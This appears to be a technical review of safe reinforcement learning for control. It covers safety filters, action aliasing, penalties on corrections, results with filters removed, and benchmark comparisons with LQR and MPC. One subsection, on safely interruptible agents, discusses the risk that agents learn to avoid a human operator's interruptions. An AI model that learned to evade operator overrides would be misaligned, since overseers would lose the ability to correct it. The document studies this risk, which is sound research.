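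### What the trained policy has acquired

Only the training program uses the penalties, multipliers and termination rules. The trained policy is a network that turns observations into actions, and in the states visited during training, those actions kept the plant within its limits often enough. The network does not check the plant's position against the 10 m limit. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. El Mabsout notes that agents trained on the same reward may behave very differently, sometimes because of the random seed alone, so a test of one policy is weak evidence of how another will behave.

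The critic, the network that estimates future reward, comes closer to representing the limit than the policy does. Massiani and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, a single value threshold separates states from which the plant can stay safe from states where violating the limit is unavoidable. If the exact value function is smooth enough, it can also serve as a control barrier function. But a trained critic only approximates that function and is least reliable in states that training rarely reached. Engineers also usually deploy the policy without the critic.

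The difference matters when a limit changes. Suppose a policy has learned to stop the cart before an end stop at 10 m, and someone moves the end stop to 9 m. With MPC or a safety filter, the engineer changes one number. The learned policy still starts braking at 6 m when the cart is moving at 4 m/s, so the cart hits the new end stop at 2 m/s. The policy could adapt only if it observed the distance to the end stop and had trained with the end stop in different places.

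## Training with a safety filter, and taking it away

A policy that learns from penalties or terminated runs has to break a limit before it can learn to stay within it. A safety filter prevents violations even during training, but it also removes the experience that could have taught the agent where the limit is. The agent may learn to propose safe commands, or it may keep proposing unsafe ones that the filter corrects every time. The plant can behave the same in both cases until someone switches the filter off, for example because a robot's computer is too slow to run it.

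*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts such methods by how they treat unsafe actions:

- Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.
- Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or a backup controller's command.
- Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal.

In tests on a simulated pendulum and quadcopter, all three methods kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

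### Action aliasing

Suppose actions up to 0.5 are safe in some state, and the filter projects anything larger to 0.5. Proposals of 0.6, 0.9 and 2.0 then all execute as 0.5, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The learner can't tell from the reward that 0.6 is closer to safe than 2.0, or that either proposal was unsafe.

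Clipping at the actuator's range is the simplest case of projection, and it causes action windup for the same reason.

When an action has several components, the filter may hide the effects of only some of the proposed values. If two motors must each stay at or below 0.5, a proposal of (0.9, 0.2) executes as (0.5, 0.2), and the learner can still find out whether 0.2 was a good choice for the second motor. But every proposal with both values above 0.5 executes as (0.5, 0.5), a corner of the safe set, so the learner can't find out how either proposed value would have worked.

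Aliasing does no harm if 0.5 is the best action and the filter stays on. If the best action is 0.3, an agent that proposes 0.9 gets no improvement until its proposals fall below 0.5.

Replacement by a backup controller also causes aliasing, since every unsafe proposal in a given state triggers the same command. But the outcome usually changes abruptly at the edge of the safe range. For example, a proposal of 0.5 executes unchanged while 0.51 may trigger full braking, so a policy with some noise encounters both outcomes. This may be one reason replacement did well in the comparison.

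### Two places to put the filter

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including a projection filter in actor–critic training. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm stores the proposed actions and the critic learns their values. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic learns only the values of executed actions. The algorithm then has to differentiate through the filter to compute how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

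With the filter in the policy, let u be the proposal and a = min(u, 0.5) the executed action. The gradient for a policy parameter θ is

dQ/dθ = (dQ/da) · (da/du) · (du/dθ).

The middle factor is 1 when u is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above. Suppose the best action is 0.3 and the policy proposes 0.9. Even if the critic correctly estimates that an action smaller than 0.5 would be better, the gradient is zero because the middle factor is zero.

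With the filter in the environment, the algorithm uses the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to u itself. The true value is the same for every proposal above 0.5, so a perfect critic would also give a zero gradient there. A neural network only approximates this flat region, so its estimate usually has some slope, which can make it more useful here than a perfect critic.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable return and produce identical updates in algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose critic estimates the value of the state alone. The choice therefore matters mainly for algorithms whose critic takes the action as an input.

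### Penalizing the correction

The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty on the size of the correction, w·(u − a)². With w = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6, 0.16 for 0.9 and 2.25 for 2.0, so the learner again has a gradient toward 0.5. Di Natale and colleagues used this form of penalty in their heating controller.

The designer can apply the penalty in three places:

- **In the reward.** The critic then adds up future penalties too, so the penalty also counts against a safe action that leads to a correction several steps later.
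- **In the actor's loss.** This version covers only the present correction. It pulls the proposal to the edge of the safe range but no further.
- **In a second critic.** Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate network that estimates the discounted total of future corrections. The filter can then stay in the policy, and the agent still learns to avoid later corrections.

They tested these versions on four simulated tasks with TD3, an actor–critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state. They tried four weights for each penalty and ran training seven times per setting. The table gives the average test return with the best weight. Values closer to zero are better.

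| Task | Filter in environment | Same, penalty in reward | Filter in policy | Same, penalty in actor's loss | Same, second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilize a quadcopter | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigate around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heat a building, charge a battery | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

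Without a penalty, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With a penalty, it matched or beat the alternative, but training took about 4 to 12 times as long. The three columns with a penalty report the best of four penalty weights, which makes their results look better than they are.

The second critic did better in tasks where staying safe also helped complete the task, as in balancing, because the best action was well inside the safe range. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocked the direct route, so the best safe action was usually at the edge of the safe range, and the simpler penalty was enough.

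A penalty in the reward can make the agent much less dependent on the filter. With TD3 on the quadcopter, the filter intervened 194 times per run without a penalty and 46 times with the largest one. In the building, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, where the filter hardly ever intervened anyway, the largest penalty lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

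The penalty can instead make the filter intervene more often. When A2C agents trained on the navigation task, the filter intervened 57 times per run without a penalty and 100 times with a penalty weight of 1 or 2. The return also fell, from −19.5 to −50 or lower. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this task to the conflict between safety and reaching the goal.

### How heavily agents rely on correction

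An agent can still do its task when it relies on correction almost all the time. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) counted how often agents proposed forbidden actions during training. On one task with a simulated robot arm, two agents with a projection filter proposed them in 98% and 97% of training steps, although both were penalized for violations. On a hopping task with a different limit, agents trained with the same two methods proposed them in less than 4% of steps.

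A proposal just outside the limit counts the same in these shares as one far beyond it, and the shares include the early, nearly random part of training. They still show that a penalty does not reliably stop an agent from proposing forbidden actions.

Brahmanage and colleagues avoid most corrections by changing what the policy outputs. Before training the agent, they train a normalizing flow, a network that never maps two inputs to the same output, to turn the policy's output into an allowed action. If the allowed range is −1 to 0.5, a simple version would be a = −0.25 + 0.75z for an output z between −1 and 1. Every z gives a different allowed action, so there is no aliasing.

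In practice, a flow is less exact, so a projection still corrects the forbidden actions it proposes. On the eight tasks with known action limits, between 0.01% and 5% of proposals were forbidden. The returns were similar to those of the two agents with a projection filter and a penalty, so constant correction had reduced those agents' performance little, if at all.

Aliasing can also stop an agent from learning at all. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026) trained agents behind a filter that used a Koopman model of the plant, built from data. Such a model transforms the measurements into a longer list of quantities that change almost linearly, which keeps the filter's calculation simple. The filter was part of the environment, the arrangement in which Markgraf and colleagues had found aliasing less harmful.

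On two tasks that involve balancing a pole on a cart, 4 of 10 training runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range onto a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run, so the actor had almost no gradient to follow.

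Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron then subtracted a penalty on corrections from the reward. With a weight of 0.3, all four runs recovered and had returns between 134 and 137. With a weight of 1, one of the four recovered only partly.

### Removing the filter

Switching the filter off directly tests what an agent has learned. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of an agent that had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional space without hitting obstacles or walls. One trained with a filter based on a control barrier function, one with an additional safety reward, one with both and one with neither.

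The safety reward subtracts two penalties. Suppose the filter allows speeds up to 0.5 towards a wall. The first penalty is the excess over 0.5. The second is 1 − exp(−(u − a)²/0.25), which grows with the size of the correction, u − a, but never exceeds 1. Before weighting, the total penalties for proposals of 0.6, 0.9 and 2.0 are therefore about 0.14, 0.87 and 2.5. This reward uses the filter's formula but does not require the filter to change any action.

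The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the agent succeeded.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the first two agents were almost indistinguishable. Without it, the agent trained with only the filter failed in most environments and did worse than the agent trained without protection. A likely reason is that the ordinary task reward penalized collisions. The unprotected agent received that penalty in training, whereas the filter prevented the collisions that would have triggered it.

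Nearly all of the safety that remained without the filter came from the reward. Adding the filter to training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of eight environments in a thousand, which chance could easily explain. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues trained and tested the agents with random disturbances to their motion: 91.7% with the filter in training and 87.6% without it. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

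Even the best agent lost something when the filter was gone. Its failure rate rose from 1.0% to 7.3%.

Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train policies for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles that it located with a depth camera, even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and outdoor concrete stairs without a camera image of the steps. It also succeeded on 30 cm steps, but caught its feet and stumbled on them when it used a policy trained without the safety method.

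These tests show that the method can work on real hardware, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. They also do not compare the humanoid with one trained on the safety reward alone. The filter relied on a simplified model, such as one of the robot's horizontal velocity, so it did not guarantee the safety of the whole body even during training.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron ran a similar test on agents trained with a filter and a correction penalty. The next table gives the share of episodes in which the plant broke a limit the filter was meant to enforce. The baseline is ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) agents, which had no filter or safety penalty and were tested on a different set of episodes.

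| Task | Filter on | Filter off | Ordinary SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart, hold position | 0% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Pole on cart, follow a path | 0% | 15.3% | 58.0% |
| Quadcopter in a plane, follow a path | 0.4% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Quadcopter in 3D, hold position | 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Quadcopter in 3D, follow a path | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The quadcopter agents had learned to stay almost entirely within the protected limits without the filter. On the first task, however, the trained agent was about as unsafe without its filter as an agent trained without one. The correction penalty had fixed the stalled runs on that task but had not taught the agent to stay within the limit.

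Agents trained with PPO and the same filter, but without the correction penalty in the reward, did worse on the planar path-following task. With the filter removed, they broke a protected limit in 37% of episodes, close to the 40% for ordinary PPO agents.

On two simulated running tasks, the filter was unreliable because its model predicted ground contact poorly. One agent exceeded its speed limit at some point in about 80% of episodes, whether the filter was on or off. The other did so in 28% of episodes with the filter on and 84% with it off. A test with the filter off is therefore hard to interpret without the result for the same policy with the filter on.

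### The case for leaving the filter on

If the filter always stays on, the agent does not need to learn the limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a designer can build the filter and train the task policy separately without lowering the best achievable performance.

The proof concerns a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. Here an action is safe if it keeps the plant inside the largest invariant set within the plant's limits. A perfect filter would let the cart coast at 4 m/s until exactly 6 m and then brake fully.

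The argument has two steps:

1. Every action that leaves the filter is safe. No policy behind the filter can therefore earn more than the best safe policy.
2. The best safe policy only proposes safe actions, and the filter leaves these unchanged. That policy is therefore available to an agent that trains behind the filter.

The best return possible with the filter on must then equal the best return of any safe policy. So if training gets within some small amount of the best return with the filter on, the policy and filter together get within the same amount of the best safe policy's return.

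This theorem is consistent with the poor results after the filter is removed. Under the theorem, proposals of 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0 are equally good because they all result in the same executed action. A policy that proposes 2.0 at every step can therefore be optimal with the filter in place and still perform disastrously once it is removed.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car that had either to reach a goal among pillars or to circle quickly inside a square wall. Before each action, one version of their filter simulated that action and then a learned backup manoeuvre. It let the action through only if the car could then reach a known safe state, such as standing still. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs per task. The agents trained with it matched or exceeded the returns of CPO and of a SAC agent whose episodes ended at each violation.

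A second version used a network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either alternative. Oh and colleagues used networks for both filters because the car's observations had more than 40 variables, far too many for exact numerical methods.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem's first condition is that the filter must not be too cautious. Suppose the velocity-controlled trolley from the fifth section has a target at 9.7 m. With a perfect filter, it can travel at its full speed of 1 m/s and arrive in 9.7 s. The barrier filter with γ = 1 slows it down after 9 m, so it needs at least 10.2 s, no matter how much the controller is trained. The smooth filters that prevent chattering are therefore not perfect in this sense, although a large γ makes the delay small.

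The filter also needs an accurate model of the plant. In Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's tests, the simulated 3D quadcopter broke its altitude limit in every episode when it was made 5% heavier. Replacing the filter's learned model with the simulator's physics for the original weight made no difference, because the extra weight used up half the available thrust margin.

Another condition is that the learning algorithm converges. Oh and colleagues prove that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on every ordinary task of the relevant kind will also converge when trained with the filter. Deep reinforcement learning generally has no such guarantee. The four stalled runs on the pole-balancing tasks show that aliasing can prevent an agent from finding a good policy even when one exists. The theorem therefore describes the best possible outcome of training, and getting near it may still require a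 correction penalty.

Finally, the same filter has to be present in deployment. The fall from 98.8% to 38.7% in the navigation test shows how much can depend on this.

The case for removing the filter assumes that a policy which proposes safe actions in training will also do so in new situations. The tests covered random environments of the same kind as those in training and a limited range of hardware conditions. Yang and colleagues argue that sensor noise can make a run-time filter impractical on a humanoid and that a policy can learn to cope with noisy observations. But the same noise can also cause errors in the policy's commands, which nothing checks once the filter is removed.

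A designer can combine the two approaches. The agent in *CBF-RL* that trained with both the filter and the safety reward did best when the filter stayed on. A quadcopter policy that hardly needs its filter has some protection if the filter fails, and the filter corrects the policy's rare mistakes.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the separation result to games between two robots. Each robot has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever its opponent does. The two task policies train against each other with these filters active, without extra reward for avoiding corrections. If the policies reach an equilibrium under the filters, neither robot could do better by switching to any other safe strategy.

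The tests used four-legged robots that had to reach the opponent's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In simulation, the method had higher win rates than eight other safe-learning methods, and in hardware tests a robot played against a person. The filters were learned approximations, so these results do not directly confirm the theorem's guarantee. The guarantee that an opponent cannot exploit the policy applies only to opponents that stay safe themselves.

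### Adding a filter after training

If the filter is designed separately, an engineer might also be able to add it to a policy that trained without one. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tried this on 120 policies from three versions of SAC, two of which penalized violations during training. They tested statistically whether each policy would break a protected limit in at most 5% of episodes. The number of policies that passed rose from 78 without a filter to 114 with one.

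Performance fell more for policies that had relied more on breaking the limit. For ordinary SAC agents that balanced a pole, the average return fell only from 138 to 133. For those that ran far above their speed limit, it fell from 7,267 to 543.

The separation theorem does not cover these policies because they never trained with the filter. A policy optimized for an unfiltered plant may repeatedly head for a state that the filter keeps it from reaching. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of such policies oscillating as they kept triggering the filter. Training with the filter lets the agent learn that the route is blocked and look for another.

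### Learning to avoid being overridden

Designers use a correction penalty to teach an agent to avoid being overridden. This is useful when the override protects a temperature limit or prevents a collision, but it can be dangerous when the override comes from a human operator, because the agent may learn to avoid the operator instead of the behaviour that made the operator step in.

Orseau and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) whether interruptions can teach an agent this without any penalty. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot outside and bring it in. If the robot learns that going outside is often interrupted, it may stay inside even on dry days.

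Suppose sorting is worth 8, carrying is worth 10, and an interrupted trip is worth 2. The operator interrupts half of all trips. Ignoring discounting, two learning algorithms draw different conclusions:

- **Q-learning** updates the value of going outside towards the value of the best next action, which is carrying. The estimate approaches 10, so the robot goes outside.
- **Sarsa**, a related algorithm, updates it towards the value of the next action the robot actually takes. That action is worth 10 half the time and 2 half the time, so the estimate approaches 6, and the robot stays inside.

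Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa does not, but a small change to its update fixes this. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must still allow this. A safety filter that blocks every unsafe action does not meet this condition.

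The result also depends on which action the algorithm records. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, so the algorithm stores the action the robot actually took. If it stored the proposed action instead, as it does when a filter is part of the environment, the outcomes of interrupted trips would count towards the value of carrying. That value would approach 6, and the Q-learning robot would stay inside too.

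Storing the proposed action makes sense when the safety filter is permanent, because the corrections will continue in deployment and the agent should account for them when it plans. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tried storing the executed action instead, so the critic never trained on the unsafe proposals it had to evaluate for the actor. Results were the same on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, one of the five training runs stalled despite the correction penalty, and the resulting policy broke a protected limit in 92% of its test episodes.

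## Direct comparisons of classical and learned controllers

Researchers have to run a learned controller and a classical one on the same plant to find out which handles limits better. The result depends heavily on which classical controller they choose. PID and LQR don't account for state limits, but MPC does, so a learned policy may handle limits better than LQR and still do worse than MPC.

### An underwater vehicle with a saturated rudder

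*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared four learned controllers with an LQR that had integral action. The learned controllers used PPO, TD3, TD3's simpler predecessor deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and plans with it. The reward was the negative of the LQR cost, so all five controllers had the same objective. They also received the same inputs, including the accumulated tracking error.

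In the hardest test, a simulated underwater vehicle had to make a heading change large enough to saturate its rudder, which could deflect at most 20 degrees either way and move at most 30 degrees per second. Agyei and colleagues also added a lag that was missing from the LQR's model and from the policies' training. They introduced a disturbance after 15 s and sensor noise after 20 s.

The LQR's integral wound up, and the heading oscillated without bound. All four learned controllers settled:

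| Controller | Overshoot | Settling time | Largest rudder command |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 58% | 17.7 s | 20.0° |
| TD3 | 46% | 23.1 s | 19.6° |
| PPO | 23% | 25.0 s | 8.6° |
| TD-MPC2 | 20% | 24.6 s | 12.5° |

PPO and TD-MPC2 never came close to the rudder's maximum angle, so they mostly avoided saturation instead of recovering from it.

The paper describes no anti-windup for the LQR. The learned controllers can manage without such protection, which the paper presents as an advantage. But the failed LQR baseline lacked a standard component that an engineer can add in a few lines of code, using conditional integration or back-calculation.

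Anti-windup might have been enough to keep the LQR stable, because saturation is a more likely cause of the instability than the added lag. At low frequencies the lag acts like a delay of about 0.05 s, and in ordinary conditions the LQR could tolerate an extra delay of 0.69 s. However, the study did not test the lag and the saturation separately. Agyei and colleagues caution that the result does not show superiority over dedicated robust control methods.

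Two other choices favour the learned controllers. The LQR used the same cost weights on every plant, whereas an engineer would normally tune them for each one. The main results come from the best of five training runs for each algorithm. Agyei and colleagues report the spread across all five runs only for the ordinary heading test, where TD3's overshoot was 11% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so it is unknown how many of the other runs would have stayed stable with a saturated rudder.

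### Stability margins and failures in training

Agyei and colleagues also measured how much error each controller could tolerate in ordinary conditions. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response to a command can grow before the loop becomes unstable, and the delay margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate. The LQR had a much larger gain margin than the learned controllers on all three simulated plants. It also had a larger delay margin on two of them, but all four learned controllers tolerated more delay on the spring plant.

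| Plant | Gain margin, LQR | Gain margin, learned | Delay margin, LQR | Delay margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 40.0 dB | 1.8–2.5 dB | 1.70 s | 0.70–1.61 s |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 21.2 dB | 1.4–2.9 dB | 0.17 s | 0.25–0.52 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 25.3 dB | 13.3–16.5 dB | 0.69 s | 0.32–0.42 s |

On the spring plant, LQR's gain margin of 21.2 dB means the plant's response could grow elevenfold before the loop became unstable. DDPG's margin of 1.4 dB allows an increase of only 18%, so an actuator slightly stronger than expected could destabilize the loop. These margins are exact only for linear controllers. For a neural network, they describe small movements around one operating point.

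The learned controllers tracked the target faster on the reactor, with rise times of 0.6 to 2.3 s against 3.9 s for the LQR. This does not by itself show that learning gives better control, because the reactor model is linear, and on a linear plant without limits, LQR minimises the cost function that all five controllers shared. A faster response must therefore increase another term in that function, such as control effort, which was higher for all four learned controllers. An engineer who preferred a faster response could also get one from the LQR by changing its weights.

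Agyei and colleagues also counted the training episodes in which the underwater vehicle's response became unstable or unbounded. The averages per training run were 106 for DDPG, 108 for TD3, 1,096 for PPO and 3,972 for TD-MPC2. In a simulator these episodes only waste computing time, but on a real vehicle any of them could cause damage. The LQR is calculated rather than trained, so it has no such episodes.

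All five controllers also completed a series of altitude changes on a real 27-gram quadcopter. The LQR had the lowest squared tracking error (1.60, against 1.80 to 2.30 for the others) but the largest overshoot (30%, against 22% to 29%). Agyei and colleagues conclude that in standard tasks the learned controllers do not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action.

### Spacecraft docking under seventeen limits

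The underwater vehicle comparison tested an action limit, while *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) tested state limits on a small simulated satellite that had to dock with another spacecraft to refuel it. The seventeen limits included a cone-shaped approach corridor with a half-angle of 30°, a maximum closing speed that depended on distance, and resource budgets. At 10 m from the docking port, the satellite could be at most 5.8 m off the corridor's axis.

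The policy learned the limits through probabilistic termination, in which larger violations make a run more likely to end. The classical controller was an LQR that followed a planned approach path.

| Controller | Episodes that ended in docking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 100% | On 33.1% of steps |
| Learned policy | 78.7% ± 21.1% | About a third of the LQR's rate |

If the two violation rates use the same measure, the learned policy still broke a limit on roughly 11% of steps. Neither controller would be acceptable with hard limits. The lower rate may be partly due to the failed dockings, because a satellite that stays away from the port spends fewer steps where the approach is most difficult.

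Arora and colleagues point out that the LQR broke limits its quadratic cost cannot express. It could not trade a slower approach for staying inside the corridor. The comparison therefore shows that training with the limits leads to fewer violations than using a controller that ignores them, but not whether learning was the best way to take the limits into account.

Without an MPC baseline, nobody can tell how many of the learned policy's violations were avoidable. The corridor constrains position, and the speed limit constrains speed and distance together, so both fit directly into an MPC problem. With an accurate model, a suitable terminal set and a feasible starting point, MPC would satisfy both constraints at every step. It would probably have docked with far fewer violations than either controller. If it had not, its failures would have helped to identify starting points from which no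 controller could meet all the limits.

MPC would have had difficulties too. Resource budgets apply to the whole approach, so an MPC controller with a short horizon would have to track how much of each budget remains as an extra state. The satellite's computer would also have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas the learned policy needs only one pass through a network with 75,273 parameters.

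Keeping the LQR and adding a reference governor, as in the cart example, would have been a less drastic change. *Constrained Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Kim, Kee and colleagues, 2024) presents a governor designed for this kind of task. The approaching spacecraft follows a time-shifted copy of the target's trajectory instead of the target's current position. The governor reduces the time shift to zero only as fast as the constraints allow.

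### An early result on electric motors

*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) contains one of the earlier comparisons of classical and learned controllers at a state limit. Ten DDPG agents learned to control the speed of a simulated DC motor. Exceeding a safety limit, such as the one on current, ended the run with the lowest possible reward.

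The agents broke limits at a steady rate throughout the 7.5 million training steps, and Traue and colleagues state that the agents did not learn to hold the limits. They suggest that the best control runs the current close to its maximum, where a little exploration noise is enough to exceed it. They also reduced the noise during training, so the agents may have moved closer to the limit as the noise shrank.

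The classical controller used two proportional–integral (PI) loops, an outer one for speed and an inner one for current. This arrangement lets a designer limit the current by clipping the target that the outer loop sends to the inner one. Over 100 test runs, the PI controller's average speed error was about half that of a trained agent (0.032 versus 0.063).

This result is weak evidence about current methods, because the agents used an early algorithm and a network with one small hidden layer, and were trained without a cost budget, graded termination or a safety filter. *Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024), a review, describes newer motor controllers that use TD3 and variants of DQN. The failure still shows that ending the run at a limit does not guarantee that an agent learns to respect it.

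### When only one controller knows the limit

Comparisons with MPC can be uneven in the opposite direction. *MPCritic* (Lawrence, Banker and Mesbah, 2025) combined MPC with learning by having the controller learn its model and cost function from experience while its limits stayed fixed. The paper compared this controller with a neural network trained by TD3. The test plant was linear and unstable, with four state variables and four actions, all meant to stay between −1 and 1.

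The table covers the last ten episodes of each of ten training runs. An episode lasted 50 steps.

| Controller | Average return | Standard deviation | Most state-limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with learned parameters | −65 | 14 | 3 |
| Neural network | −136 | 147 | 49 |

The violation counts are less decisive than they look, because the MPC had the state limit in its optimisation while the network's reward contained no term for it. The reward penalised large states and actions smoothly, with no added penalty for crossing the limit at 1, so the network had no way of learning that the limit existed. Lawrence, Banker and Mesbah acknowledge that a designer could change the reward to discourage violations, but note that this would not readily provide a guarantee against them.

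The returns are more informative, because both controllers were trained to maximise the same reward. The MPC's returns were higher on average and varied much less between runs, even though it had to satisfy an additional constraint. It reached the network's final performance in fewer than 1,000 updates, partly because it also learned from its errors in predicting the next state, which give more information per step than the reward alone.

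### A comparison with the same limits on both sides

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an even comparison. It used a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. The controllers had to use as little energy as possible while keeping the temperature within a band that narrowed when the occupants were at home.

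MPC, SAC and DDPG all minimised energy use plus a weight w times the violation. Liebeskind and colleagues tested all three with twelve weights up to 2, and also trained SAC and DDPG with a weight of 100. They also tested stricter versions: an MPC with a penalty large enough to act as a hard limit, and two Lagrangian learners with a violation budget of zero. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods. One kelvin-hour (K h) is one degree outside the band for one hour.

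| Controller | Energy, kWh/m² | Violation, K h |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Lagrangian SAC | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| Lagrangian DDPG | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

With a weight of 2, the three algorithms used almost the same energy, but the learned controllers violated the band about twice as much as MPC. With a weight of 100, SAC had slightly smaller violations than the strictest MPC but used 35% more energy.

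No controller eliminated violations, because some runs started outside the band and the house had no cooling. These violations also drove the Lagrangian learners' multiplier to its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs, since the multiplier can only rise when the budget is zero. The learners were then using a fixed weight that the designer had chosen, although the method is supposed to learn the weight during training.

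The PI controller's large violations are partly due to missing information. The other controllers received forecasts of when the band would narrow, so they could heat the house in advance. The PI controller had no forecasts, and half of its violation fell within two hours of such a change.

MPC also had more information than the learned controllers. It received forecasts of the heat given off by the occupants and estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor. All the forecasts were exact, and its model came from data on the same simulated house. In the two cold test periods, MPC generally achieved the better trade-off between energy use and comfort, while SAC did better in the mildest period.

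The learned controllers took 0.02 ms per decision, while MPC took about 4 s. The difference did not matter in a house where the controller acts every 15 minutes, but it would on a quadcopter.

### When the MPC's model is wrong

A learned policy is most likely to outperform MPC when the model misses something about the plant. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) tested this on five simulated tasks. They tuned both the MPC and the learned controllers, and trained PPO and SAC five times each. The table gives the average cost of the better of these two algorithms, and lower is better.

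| Task | Missing from the MPC's model | Cost, MPC | Cost, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Random changes in speed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Random changes in all four states | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | Friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Control a chemical reactor | Correct reaction rates | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| Stabilize a quadcopter | Air effects near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 |

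SAC beat MPC in all five runs on the uneven track. In the other four tasks, no run of the better of the learned algorithms beat MPC.

Schulte and colleagues explain the pattern with two measurements. They first compare the MPC with an ideal version that knows every future disturbance. On the reactor and the quadcopter, this knowledge reduced the cost by less than 5%, because ordinary feedback already corrected most of the model's error. Where the knowledge would help, they test whether the model's errors depend on the plant's state and the controller's action. A policy can learn to anticipate errors that do, such as those caused by the force from an uneven track, but not random noise.

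An engineer could also learn the missing force from data and add it to the MPC's model. Schulte and colleagues mention this approach but did not test it. Their result therefore shows that learning helps when the model is wrong in a predictable way, but not that a neural network has to replace the MPC. They also report only costs, so the study does not show which controller stayed within its limits better.

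A learned policy can also perform worse because it is too cautious. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with dynamic programming, which calculates the best action for every cell in a grid of states. Both methods steered a simulated vehicle while limiting the probability of any violation during the whole run. Their routes were generally similar, but in one environment the learned policy did not use a narrow gap that would have shortened its route. Its training had started from the safest possible policy and apparently settled on a good solution near it. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, significantly longer than dynamic programming.

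Some studies combine the two approaches. In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026), simulated racing cars had to drive at the edge of the track and at their actuator limits. An MPC with a learned cost function outperformed neural networks that chose the commands directly, and it followed the course better than an MPC with hand-tuned weights. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a PPO agent in a navigation task broke a constraint in 4.6% of episodes. Adding an MPC-based safety check eliminated these violations but reduced the agent's average reward from 959 to 843.

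### Separating learning from weak baselines

In most of the lopsided results, the losing controller lacked something that an engineer could have supplied:

| Study | Controller that did worse | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agyei and colleagues | LQR with integral action | Anti-windup and separate tuning for each plant |
| Arora and colleagues | LQR, on violations | Any representation of the state limits |
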